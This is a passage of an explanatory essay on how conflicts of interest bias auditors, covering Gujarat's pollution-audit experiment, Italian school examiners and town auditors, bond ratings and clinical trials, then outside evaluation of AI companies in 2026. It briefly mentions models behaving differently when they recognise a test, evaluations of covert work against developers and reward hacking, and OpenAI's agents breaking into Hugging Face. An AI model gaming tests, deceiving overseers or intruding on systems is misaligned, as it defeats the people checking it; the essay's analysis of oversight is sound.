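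The new terms did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, but only 14% of back-checks fell in that range. About 30% of plants in each group filed no audit report, and the plants that did file may not have been typical. When Duflo and colleagues reweighted the data so that the plants with reports resembled the whole sample, the estimated reduction in false compliance fell from 23 percentage points to 19.

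### The same auditors under both sets of terms

Auditors volunteered to work under the new terms, so the results might have improved only because the more honest firms came forward. The researchers could test this because some audit firms, nine of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both sets of terms at once.

Among audit firms that worked under both arrangements, a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants assigned to it by lot than at plants that had hired it. The difference across all firms was 15 points. A better selection of firms therefore can't explain the result. Auditors' awareness that researchers were studying them can't explain it either, and neither can the higher fees, which gave them more money to spend on their work, because both would have improved a firm's reports for both kinds of plant.

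This comparison is less certain when it accounts for the plants' actual pollution. Measured against the back-checks, the same firm's readings were 0.15 standard deviations higher under the new terms, compared with 0.21 across all firms. Because fewer plants were back-checked, the 0.15 difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). A firm could also employ several teams and might have sent more careful people to the assigned plants. The experiment shows that the same firms reported differently under different terms, but not that every auditor did.

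The misreporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, unlike the sincere bias Bazerman and colleagues describe, in which auditors who depend on a client come to believe what suits the client. A firm that reports accurately for one plant and falsely for another in the same season probably knows the difference, and an auditor who invents a reading is not making an honest error of judgement. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that better terms of engagement can reduce deliberate misreporting, but much weaker evidence about sincere bias in questions that require judgement.

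### How the factories responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Plants under the new terms polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the research network the four economists belong to, puts the reduction at 28%. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

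The share of readings within the limits rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The improvement came from roughly the dirtiest fifth of readings, which fell but often stayed above the limit. The board's penalties explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution less than 1.5 times the limit, fewer than 10% of the board's actions were closure warnings or orders to cut off the plant's electricity. When they found pollution above 10 times the limit, more than 70% were. An accurate report therefore put a very dirty plant at much greater risk of severe penalties than a plant slightly over the limit.

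The average reduction also depends partly on a few plants under the old terms that had extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations (standard error 0.06). Duflo and colleagues argue that the high readings are genuine, because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them were very dirty. Even so, the effect on pollution is less certain than the effect on reporting.

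The researchers estimate the reform's benefits at $7,300 per plant and its costs at $1,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. The cost estimate includes the equipment that plants bought to reduce pollution but not the expense of running it.

### Which of the changes mattered

Duflo and colleagues introduced the lottery, the fixed fee and the back-checks together, and a year later they also began paying all auditors under the new terms for accuracy. The sample was too small to test each part separately, so the experiment can't show how much any one change would have achieved alone, or that choosing auditors by lot is enough to make them honest.

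The researchers argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work, so back-checks would have less effect. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could pay its assigned auditor on the side for a good report. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking readings, assigning auditors by lottery wouldn't make the readings accurate.

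A higher fee alone would probably not have worked. The researchers estimate that doing the work properly added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, while the new terms raised the average payment by only 21,000. An auditor who expected no checks would usually have made more money by taking the higher fee and continuing to invent readings.

There is some evidence about paying auditors for accuracy, but it does not come from random assignment. When the bonus began at the start of the second year, reported pollution under the new terms jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old terms, after falling during the first year as the plants became cleaner. The timing suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but two other changes could each explain part of the jump. The number of audit firms working under the new terms rose from 18 to 27, and auditors had just seen how the formula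 scored their first-year readings.

Auditors already reported more pollution under the new terms in the first season of the experiment, before any bonus, so the lottery, the higher fee and the back-checks seem to have had an effect without it. Back-checks may also matter by themselves. After the colleges checked one of an audit firm's clients under the old terms, the firm reported more accurately at other plants under those terms, apparently because it realised they might be checked too.

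### What Gujarat kept

The board's leadership approved a permanent reform in 2012, but the reform needed the High Court's consent, which came only in 2015. J-PAL reports that since March 2015 the board's software has assigned auditors at random across the state, so that neither officials nor auditors can influence the choice. Industries pay a fixed price for the audit.

Random assignment appears to have lasted. Simpliance's *Gazette Notifications* (2020) records a board order to allot auditors for 2020–21 "through randomization", though the pandemic had delayed the start of the audits. India's national auditor, the CAG, also describes the board as assigning audits every year.

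The back-checks did not survive in the same way. J-PAL said in its press release *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* that the new guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found that as of 2019 officials were only reading through the reports, and that nobody was repeating measurements at the plants. A former official told 3ie that the board had adopted the "practicable" suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie thinks the reason may have been a shortage of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors.

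Gujarat therefore kept the lottery and the fixed fee but not the checks that, the researchers argue, make side payments risky. Neither J-PAL nor 3ie reports measuring audit accuracy again under this reduced version. The 80% fall in false reporting was measured under the full set of reforms and may not apply to the current system.

*The plumbing of third party audits*, a 2017 blog post, predicted this difficulty. It argues that a weak public administration cannot sustain the effort of checking the auditors, and that testing a simpler system would have been more useful. Gujarat's experience supports this criticism. The post is less convincing when it calls the main result obvious on the grounds that third-party audits will of course reduce pollution. Gujarat had required third-party audits since 1996, and the experiment found that about 29% of the readings under that system were falsely reported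 as compliant. The experiment compared two kinds of third-party audit, and the size of the difference between them was not obvious.

Other Indian states were slower to act. In a 2017 order, the Odisha State Pollution Control Board offered to exempt medium-risk plants from routine inspections if they submitted a report by an auditor the board had picked at random. But according to 3ie, neither Odisha nor Andhra Pradesh, which had also considered the idea, had changed its system by 2019. Both states lacked Gujarat's court order and its existing pool of auditors.

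The national government has since adopted random assignment through its Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, which create a register of environmental auditors and assign them to projects by lot, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* warns that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine the auditors' credibility. Environmentalists quoted in Hindustan Times' *Env ministry amends guidelines for industries to cut repeated renewals, compliance burden* fear that handing inspections to private auditors will give industry free rein. Gujarat's results suggest that the success of the rules will depend heavily on whether anyone repeats the auditors' measurements.

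### How far the results apply to AI

AI evaluation has the same conflict of interest that the experiment set out to reduce. In tests of dangerous capabilities, a low result can suit a developer just as a low pollution reading suits a factory. Gujarat's auditors also scheduled their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters on the day of the audit. AI evaluators have a similar problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently from usual.

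Many auditors in Gujarat seem to have invented results, but there is no evidence that outside evaluators of AI do. The 80% reduction in false reporting is therefore a poor forecast of what assigned evaluators would change in AI.

Gujarat's auditors also measured physical quantities by an agreed method, and each pollutant had a legal limit. Among AI results, benchmark scores are the most similar to these measurements. A second evaluator could rerun a random sample of the tests, and the comparison could be more reliable than in Gujarat because a developer can keep a model version unchanged, while a factory's emissions vary from day to day. The developer and evaluator would first have to agree on the test harness, the budget and the scoring rule.

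Even then, a back-check that uses the same method can expose an invented or careless result, but it can't expose a fault in the method itself, such as a token budget too small for the task.

Risk judgements are even harder to check, because no second assessment is accepted by everyone as correct. If two reviewers disagree about whether a model could hide dangerous goals, there may be no way to tell which of them is wrong. Paying reviewers for accuracy, as in Gujarat, would then mean paying them to agree with whoever did the back-check.

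The experiment also had far more participants than AI evaluation could supply. With hundreds of plants, the researchers could see that readings clustered below the limit, a pattern that would be invisible among a handful of leading AI developers. They had dozens of interchangeable audit firms, whereas few organisations can test the most advanced AI systems, and each needs time to learn how a system works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields such as financial auditing, where getting to know a client is expensive, and longer assignments would make sense for AI too.

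Finally, the board could require a plant to accept its assigned auditor and could have the plant's electricity cut off if the results were bad enough. The plants that cleaned up were mainly those that faced severe penalties. An AI developer that can refuse an evaluator, or ignore the findings with little penalty, has less reason to respond as those plants did, even if the evaluator's report is accurate.

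## Assigned examiners in schools, town halls, credit rating and clinical trials

The Gujarat experiment combined random assignment, new pay and back-checks. Studies in other fields come closer to testing such changes one at a time. In Italy, officials sent outside examiners to randomly chosen school classes, and a new law replaced auditors chosen by mayors with ones drawn at random. In the United States, a credit rating agency began charging the companies it rated instead of investors. In clinical trials, researchers have compared outside assessors with local ones, and assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received with those who did not.

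### Outside examiners in Italian primary schools

In the 2009–10 school year, all second and fifth graders in Italy sat national tests in Italian and mathematics. INVALSI, the institute that runs the tests, sent outside examiners to a sample of classes to see that schools followed the rules. *When the Cat is Near, the Mice Won't Play* (Bertoni, Brunello and Rocco, 2012) used this sample to measure how much an outsider's presence changed the scores.

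INVALSI chose schools at random within each region, with larger schools more likely to be chosen, and then randomly chose one or two classes per grade in each school. In the fifth grade, it chose 2,000 of about 30,500 classes, in 1,385 of 7,700 schools. In each chosen class, an examiner watched the test, copied the pupils' answers onto official answer sheets and sent them to INVALSI. In all other classes, a teacher from the same school supervised the test. The supervisor was never the class's own teacher or a teacher of the tested subject, but the class's own teacher helped copy the answers.

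The results did not affect teachers' pay, school budgets or pupils' progress. But the government had said the tests should count in judging teachers, and principals could publish their school's results, so schools had some reason to want high scores.

The lottery produced three kinds of class: those with an examiner, those without one in a school where an examiner sat in another room, and those in schools with no examiner at all. Bertoni and colleagues could therefore split the overall effect into two parts:

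*total effect = direct effect (on the class with the examiner) + spillover (on other classes in the same school)*

| Fifth-grade mathematics | Italy | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in schools with no examiner | 65.1% | 63.9% | 64.0% | 66.8% |
| Direct effect (points) | −2.8 | −1.0 | −2.3 | −4.9 |
| Spillover (points) | −0.8 | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| Total effect (points) | −3.6 | −1.7 | −3.0 | −6.0 |

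The national fall of 3.6 points is 5.5% of the average score. The published version, *When the cat is near, the mice won't play* (2013), puts the total effect at 5.5% to 8.5%, depending on grade and subject, made up of a direct effect of 4.3% to 6.6% and a spillover of 1.2% to 1.9%.

The examiners also changed the order of the regions. In schools without examiners, the South had the highest average score. Subtracting the total effects from the averages in the table leaves about 62% for the North and 61% for the Centre and the South, with the South slightly behind. Bertoni and colleagues concluded that nobody should rank schools by raw scores. They proposed using their estimates to correct the scores of classes without an examiner. This correction would work for regional averages but would penalise honest schools in regions where cheating was common.

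### Cheating or anxiety

Bertoni and colleagues used a questionnaire that INVALSI had given to the fifth graders to test whether examiners lowered scores by making children nervous rather than by preventing cheating. In schools without examiners, 19.2% of pupils agreed that they had been too nervous to find the answers. In classes with an examiner, the share was 0.9 percentage points lower. Having an examiner made no significant difference to how many pupils had felt anxious beforehand or had thought they were doing badly, and slightly more pupils in those classes reported feeling calm.

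The researchers also looked at the spread of scores within classes in the South. Copying and help from teachers should raise weak pupils' scores most, which would make a class's scores more alike. As expected, scores were more spread out in classes with an examiner. The bottom-quartile score (the level a quarter of the class falls below) was 7.6 points lower than in schools without examiners, while the top-quartile score was 5.1 points lower.

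Finally, they measured how similar the pupils' answers were. For a question with *A* possible answers, of which a share *s* of the class chose each one,

*H = (1 − sum of all s²) / (1 − 1/A)*

*H* measures how much pupils' answers to a question differ. It is 0 if everyone in the class gives the same answer and 1 if the class divides evenly among the options. Suppose 17 of 20 pupils choose one of four options and the other three all choose another. The squared shares are 0.7225 and 0.0225, which add up to 0.745, so *H* is (1 − 0.745) / 0.75, or 0.34. With an examiner present, the average *H* rose by 0.05 in Italy as a whole and by almost 0.10 in the South.

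This last test is weaker than it looks. Wrong answers vary more than correct ones, so anything that makes pupils get more questions wrong, including anxiety, will probably raise *H*. Distraction could also hurt weak pupils more than strong ones. The questionnaire and the regional pattern are better evidence against anxiety. For anxiety to explain the regional pattern, strangers would have to upset southern children about three and a half times as much as northern ones. Cheating remains the more likely explanation for most of the fall.

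Bertoni and colleagues suggest two reasons for the spillover. Teachers in other rooms may have feared that the examiner would look in on them, although the examiner's job covered only the selected class. Or they may have curbed cheating to avoid embarrassing the colleague whose class could not cheat. Both explanations imply a smaller spillover in schools with more classes, which is what the researchers found. Because of the spillover, comparing classes only within the same school would have missed about a fifth of the effect.

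The lottery shows the effect of replacing an insider with an outsider, but not whether an examiner hired by the school would have had the same effect, since INVALSI chose all the examiners. It also can't separate the effect of having an outsider watch the pupils from that of having one copy out their answers, a task that gave local teachers a second opportunity to improve the results. Bertoni and colleagues dropped schools where the number of examined classes differed between the two grades, because the rules did not allow this and someone might have tampered with the lottery.

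### Teachers who marked their own school's exams

In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) studied the Regents Examinations, New York State's high school exit exams. Teachers used to grade these exams in their own schools.

With honest marking, about as many pupils should score one point below the pass mark as one point above it. On the Regents exams, teachers pushed scores from just below important cutoffs to just above them. In the working paper that preceded the article, Dee and colleagues estimated that teachers inflated about 40% of the scores near the cutoffs.

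The manipulation ended after a series of reforms, including a move to centralised grading, according to a summary of the working paper *The causes and consequences of test score manipulation in New York*. Because the state changed several rules, the study doesn't show that moving the marking out of pupils' own schools caused the whole improvement. Moving the marking also makes two changes at once, because a marker elsewhere has less reason than the pupil's own teacher to want the pupil to pass and probably doesn't know who the pupil is.

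Pupils did not pay these teachers, and the summary describes inflating scores as a possible "cultural norm" that spared pupils the consequences of failing. Dee and colleagues found that an inflated score raised a pupil's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of taking advanced courses by about 10. They argue that it helped pupils who might otherwise have dropped out and hurt stronger pupils, who moved on without a solid grasp of the introductory material. Their working paper adds that among pupils near a cutoff, teachers were more likely to inflate the scores of high achievers. Examiners can therefore distort results out of goodwill, and changing who paid these teachers would not have helped.

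### Italian mayors lose the choice of auditor

Every Italian municipality has one or three professional auditors who check its budget and advise on its finances. Until 2011 the town council appointed them, but the mayor controls a majority of the council and so in practice chose the auditors. An auditor served three years and could serve a second term if the mayor was satisfied. A law passed in August 2011, during the European debt crisis, replaced these appointments with selection by lottery.

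Under the Italian reform, a government office draws three names from a public list for each vacancy. The first person drawn gets the job unless he or she is ineligible or turns it down, as about 20% do. The law did not change the auditors' duties or their pay, for which national rules set a minimum and a maximum. The reform therefore isolates the effect of assignment better than the Gujarat experiment does.

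In *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, Vannutelli (2022) measured how assigning auditors by lottery affected town budgets, using data on 5,603 municipalities from 2007 to 2015. Each town entered the lottery only when its current auditor's term ended, between December 2012 and 2015. Those dates depended on old appointment cycles that mayors could not change, so Vannutelli could compare towns that already had a randomly drawn auditor with similar towns still waiting for one.

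| | Before the lottery | After |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor lives in the town | 32% | 1% |
| Auditor reappointed for a second term | 57% | 1% |
| Auditor shares a surname with a local politician | 7% | 1% |
| Average travel time from the auditor's home | 17 minutes | Over 60 minutes |

After a randomly drawn auditor arrived, a town's net surplus rose by about €16 per resident, or 8%. The net surplus is the town's revenue minus its spending, not counting transfers received from other levels of government or interest paid on old debt. Debt repayments rose by 8% to 9%. Both changes appeared in the auditor's first year and lasted the whole term.

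Towns achieved this by collecting over 20% more property tax, not by cutting services. The tax rate did not change, and property tax revenue rose more in places with more undeclared buildings. Vannutelli interprets this to mean that mayors who had tolerated tax evasion now had to act against it.

Mayors serve five years and auditors three, so even before the reform some mayors worked with an auditor their predecessor had chosen. Towns ran larger deficits and repaid less debt in years when the mayor had chosen the current auditor than in comparable years when the mayor had not.

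### Where the lottery mattered most

If the old auditors were lenient because they depended on the mayor, the lottery should have had the largest effect where that dependence was greatest. Several of Vannutelli's comparisons support this. The effect on debt repayments was about 30% larger in towns whose last chosen auditor was a local, and four times as large in towns where the police had investigated at least one case of corruption. The reform also had more effect where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still hope for a second than where the auditor could not be reappointed.

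The lottery also changed who did the audits. Almost 14,000 accountants who had never audited a municipality joined the list, making up about 60% of it. In towns with fewer than 5,000 residents, nearly all the improvement came from places that drew one of these newcomers. But budgets also improved in larger towns, where the rules allowed only experienced municipal auditors, so newcomers can't explain the whole effect. Some of it must have come from sending existing auditors to towns where they had no ties and no prospect of reappointment.

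An auditor from far away may be more impartial but knows less about the town. In Vannutelli's data, impartiality mattered more than local knowledge, since the effects were larger where the auditor lived at least an hour away. A more recent summary by Vannutelli adds that the effects grew with the auditor's expertise, which she takes as a sign of a possible trade-off between bias and information. The expertise finding is hard to reconcile with the newcomers' success in small towns, unless general accounting skill matters more than experience of municipal budgets. That is possible, since the newcomers had spent as many years in the profession as the other auditors, but the summary doesn't include figures that would settle it.

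Towns still waiting for the lottery also improved their budgets if a neighbouring town already had an auditor drawn by lottery. This spillover was about 60% as large as the main effect, a much bigger share than in the schools. Mayors may have expected to be assigned an auditor the same way and begun to prepare.

### A study that found the opposite

Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, examined the same reform and estimated that a randomly drawn auditor lowered a town's reported surplus by €34 to €42 per resident. They concluded that the new auditors were more honest and that the old ones had been helping mayors make the accounts look good.

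To support this, they tested the accounts against Benford's law, which describes how often each digit comes first in many naturally occurring sets of numbers. The expected share of numbers that begin with *d* is log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. People who invent figures often don't reproduce this pattern. In central and southern Italy, the accounts moved closer to Benford's law after the reform, but only by about 3% of the average distance from it. The reform had no effect on this measure for the country as a whole.

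The two studies disagree mainly because they compare the reformed towns with different places. Barone and colleagues included Italy's five autonomous regions, which set many of their own budget rules and did not adopt the lottery during these years. Vannutelli left these regions out, and after repeating the other team's analysis, she concluded that including them was the most likely cause of the difference.

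Figures from Barone and colleagues support her. They broke one of their estimates down into the comparisons behind it. Comparisons among towns that all got the lottery sooner or later showed a rise of about €13 per resident and made up 60% of the estimate. Comparisons with towns that never got it showed a fall of €86 and made up the other 40%:

0.60 × 13 + 0.40 × (−86) ≈ −27

Almost the whole decline therefore comes from the comparison with the autonomous regions. Under two stricter definitions of when a town counted as reformed, the comparisons among lottery towns showed falls of €7 and €12, still far smaller than the falls measured against the autonomous regions. Barone and colleagues trust the comparison with those regions more, because the comparison among lottery towns sometimes uses towns already under the lottery as a baseline. Vannutelli's method avoids both problems by using only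 towns still waiting to enter the lottery as the baseline.

The negative result is also sensitive to extreme values and town size. Without the most extreme 1% of values at each end, the fall shrinks to between €9 and €15. In towns of over 15,000 residents, the reported surplus rose by €23 to €36, although Barone and colleagues write that their results for these towns support their main finding.

Their explanation may still be partly right. Vannutelli also studied debts that towns had run up in violation of budget rules and kept out of their accounts. After the lottery, towns with a corruption investigation acknowledged and repaid 27% more such debt, while other towns acknowledged and repaid 5% less. This suggests that the new auditors exposed hidden debts in the towns under investigation. A strict auditor can make a town's finances look worse by exposing such debts and improve them by getting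 taxes collected. Neither study can fully separate the two effects, because the towns had no second audit like the one that engineering colleges carried out at the factories in Gujarat.

### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its bonds. American agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, and its rival Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in 1974. For about four years, issuers paid Moody's while investors still paid S&P, and both agencies rated many of the same bonds.

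Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, used Moody's ratings as a benchmark for S&P's. While S&P charged investors, it gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After it began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and no longer differed from those of Moody's. The effect of the switch is

*(S&P − Moody's after 1974) − (S&P − Moody's before 1974)*

A recession or a change in bond quality would affect both agencies' ratings and so largely cancel out in the comparison. A change at S&P alone in 1974, such as a new rating method, would not cancel out. But S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, either because the issuer was likely to pay higher fees or because its credit was weaker. A new method could explain this only if it happened to favour the same bonds.

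This study is about payment rather than assignment, since agencies were not chosen by lot before or after the switch. It shows that the new source of income raised ratings, but not that the higher ratings were wrong. S&P might have been too strict before, or issuers might have given it better information once they were paying. The pattern across bonds makes these explanations less likely and fits the model by Bolton and colleagues, in which agencies inflate ratings more for clients who pay more in fees.

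### Outside assessors in clinical trials

In a clinical trial, doctors at the hospital usually make the first judgement about whether each patient has had, for example, a heart attack or a relapse. Many large trials also set up an adjudication committee, a central panel of specialists who review the records and decide again.

Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016) compared the judgements of local assessors and central committees in *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment on treatment effect estimates*, a review of 47 trials with about 275,000 patients. For each trial, they calculated one odds ratio from the local judgements and another from the committee's. Each odds ratio was the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. They then divided one odds ratio by the other. The average result was 1.00 (95% confidence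 interval 0.97 to 1.04), which means that, on average, both groups of assessors found the same treatment effect.

Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) reached a very different result in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*. They collected 21 trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another (the blinded assessor) did not. The average ratio of odds ratios was 0.64, with an interval from 0.43 to 0.96, so assessors who knew the treatment made it look considerably better. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded ones would on average have found 0.80 × 0.64, or about 0.51. The assessors agreed about most patients, and disagreements about a small number were enough to produce this gap. In a companion review of 16 trials that scored patients on a scale, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2013) found that unblinded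 assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 68%.

The two results are compatible, because the local doctors were also blinded in 35 of the 47 trials with committees. They didn't know which patients had received the treatment, so they couldn't favour it, and the committee had no such bias to correct. The ratio in these 35 trials was again 1.00.

The other 12 trials better test whether outsiders help when insiders know the treatment. In ten of them, the committee reviewed only the events that local doctors had identified, so it could overrule a diagnosis but not find a missed one. In the remaining two, the committee identified events independently, and its estimates of the treatment's effect differed from the doctors' by about a quarter. Two trials are too few for a firm conclusion, and the interval includes no difference. But the contrast suggests that outsiders who see only what insiders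 pass on will correct less, a limitation that also applies to reviewers of AI developers' risk reports.

Together, the reviews suggest that blinding removes most of the bias in these judgements, and that an outsider adds little once the insiders are blinded. The evidence is imperfect, because trials were not randomly assigned to have blinded doctors, and some of the blinded assessors in the reviews by Hróbjartsson and colleagues may also have been outsiders. The finding is still useful for AI evaluations that rely on human graders, because a developer can hide from its own staff which model wrote each answer. It can't blind staff who write a risk report, since they know whose model they are judging and which conclusion would suit their employer.

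### How the four fields compare

| Setting | What changed | Chosen by lot? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian schools | An outsider supervised the test and copied the answers | Yes | Scores 5.5% to 8.5% lower |
| New York exams | Marking rules, including a move to centralised grading | No | Manipulation ended, after affecting about 40% of scores near the cutoffs |
| Italian towns | A lottery replaced the mayor's choice of auditor | Yes | Net surplus 8% higher |
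| Bond ratings | Issuers paid S&P instead of investors | No | S&P's ratings rose to the level of Moody's |
| Trials with committees | Outsiders judged again, mostly after blinded insiders | No | None on average |
| Trials with two assessors | One of them did not know the treatment | No | Unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 36% |

These effects have no common unit, so the fields can't be ranked by bias, but the variation within each field is informative. Assigning examiners lowered scores by 8.9% in southern Italy and by 2.6% in the North. New York's teachers inflated scores where a point or two decided whether a pupil passed, much as Gujarat's auditors placed their readings just under the legal limit. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more to gain. The average effect in any of these fields is therefore a poor guide to a particular case. A more useful guide is what the insider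 gains from a better result and how easily they could produce one.

The size of an effect also depends on what a study measures. The trials and the Italian schools show bias directly, because two kinds of examiner judged the same patients or similar classes. The municipal reform is better evidence of how people behave when they expect a strict examiner, since a larger surplus reflects the mayor's actions as well as the auditor's reporting.

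The results from the Italian towns also seem to contradict Duflo and colleagues, who argued that assigning auditors works only if someone checks them. Budgets improved as soon as the lottery began, though no one had announced back-checks. But the National Court of Auditors could already act on the auditors' findings. After each budget, an auditor has to fill in a detailed questionnaire for the Court, which asks about irregularities and can start proceedings against the town. The Court could also punish auditors for lax work, both before and after the lottery was introduced. Under the old system, auditors had to weigh that risk against their hope of reappointment by the mayor, which the lottery removed.

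## The terms on which outsiders evaluate AI companies

An outside evaluator of AI usually has to negotiate its terms with the company it will examine, whereas Italian law sets most of the terms on which auditors examine towns. Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that the few evaluators with more access than ordinary users worked under individual, confidential contracts. Developers' reports sometimes mentioned outside testing without naming the tester, and often left out the method. Most assessments covered a system at a single moment, and companies frequently updated their systems without letting evaluators test them again.

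Many of the paper's authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research and Epoch AI. They know these contracts at first hand, but their organisations stand to gain if companies need more audits.

### The promises of autumn 2026

The terms of outside evaluation became a public issue after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company instead of only testing the models it hands over. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly made a similar pledge. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems.

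On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that the companies pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on safety practices. CNBC (2026) noted that the promises left open who would fund the evaluators, how much access they would get and how they would report.

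OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* give more details of the assessors' work. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the commentator Zvi, quotes Apollo's terms.

| Assessor | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
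| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
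| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings |

OpenAI says that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data, monitoring systems and model versions saved at different points in training. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and often approves the individual members of the team. (The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

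Zvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI made them voluntarily, but concludes that they fall short of Altman's promise. The terms support his conclusion, since the assessors mostly cannot talk freely to staff or read their messages as an employee can.

### Who chooses the evaluator

AI developers almost always choose their own outside evaluators. Anthropic picked the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, although another part of Anthropic already had a deal with Accenture to promote its AI tools to businesses. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned the possible conflict of interest. OpenAI also picked its four assessors, and the White House accord leaves the choice to each company.

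An outside evaluator needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model or a company's internal records. METR's *Evaluation reports* lists thirteen sets of tests up to November 2025. The developer was involved in all but three, which were of open models from China.

No one has compared AI evaluators chosen by developers with evaluators assigned to them, so the argument for taking the choice away from developers relies on evidence from factories and towns. An evaluator chosen by a developer can still criticize it. Anthropic chose METR to review its risk report, and METR called part of the evidence inadequate. But readers see only the evaluators a company accepted, so they can't tell whether it turned down a stricter one.

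### Who pays

METR's policy is to refuse payment for its evaluations, but it receives access and free tokens from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, according to its *Featured Research*. METR acknowledges that this support gives it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies.

METR can afford this policy because it has other funding. CNBC reports that in August 2026 METR announced it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024. Few other evaluators could afford to refuse payment, and commercial evaluators depend on it for their income.

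Anthropic pays Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. That would resemble the arrangement in Gujarat, where a central fund paid the auditors. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, raised the problem with CNBC by asking what happens to an auditor's business after an unfavourable report. An evaluator paid a flat fee from a pool would have the same worry if its next contract still depended on the developer.

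Brundage and colleagues draw a similar lesson from accounting scandals such as Enron, in which auditors earned most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI evaluation has even fewer large clients. They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial relationships and that people wait before moving between jobs at evaluators and developers. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay evaluators that make them less dependent on the companies.

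Personal ties can matter as much as money. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some staff of AI companies, and that people working on one of its evaluations had close relationships with company employees. In experiments by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, people favoured the side they worked for whether or not their pay depended on the outcome. Friendships may have a similar effect, though those experiments didn't test it. METR says it now has a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs possible bias against the skills a project needs.

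### How much evaluators can see

Outsiders cannot learn some facts about an AI system, however well they test it. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, show where this limit lies for seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They collected 186 reports that developers published with new models, plus 248 later sources, of which 211 came entirely from third parties.

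The researchers scored each source on each topic:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | No evaluation reported |
| 1 | A vague mention |
| 2 | A concrete result, with little about the method |
| 3 | Enough detail to understand the result in context |

Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and third parties' evaluations scored 2.64. The comparison probably favors the third parties, because the researchers found most of the third-party papers by searching for evaluations on these topics, whereas a developer's report scored zero on any topic it left out. The 0.77 also seems to include reports that developers published later, since the study's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports give an average of about 0.56. The scores measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, so a detailed account of a bad test could still score 3.

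Developers now report less on some topics than they used to. Release reports scored an average of 2.25 on environmental costs in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 in the same quarter of 2025. The two quarters cover different developers and few models, four in 2022 and eleven in 2025, but individual companies cut back too. Meta described its bias tests well for OPT and the first two generations of Llama, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the study.

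To find out why, the researchers interviewed ten representatives of developers in September 2025, for 45 to 90 minutes each. One said the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies avoid looking bad by reporting nothing. Another said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". The same person said an evaluation is often run only if it helps sell the product, affects business figures or satisfies a regulator. Others blamed a shortage of staff and of good tests.

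Ten interviews, mostly with people in Europe and North America, can't show how common each motive is. A shortage of methods plausibly explains the limited reporting on privacy, but it is a poor explanation for the decline in environmental reporting, since developers were able to report on environmental impact a few years earlier.

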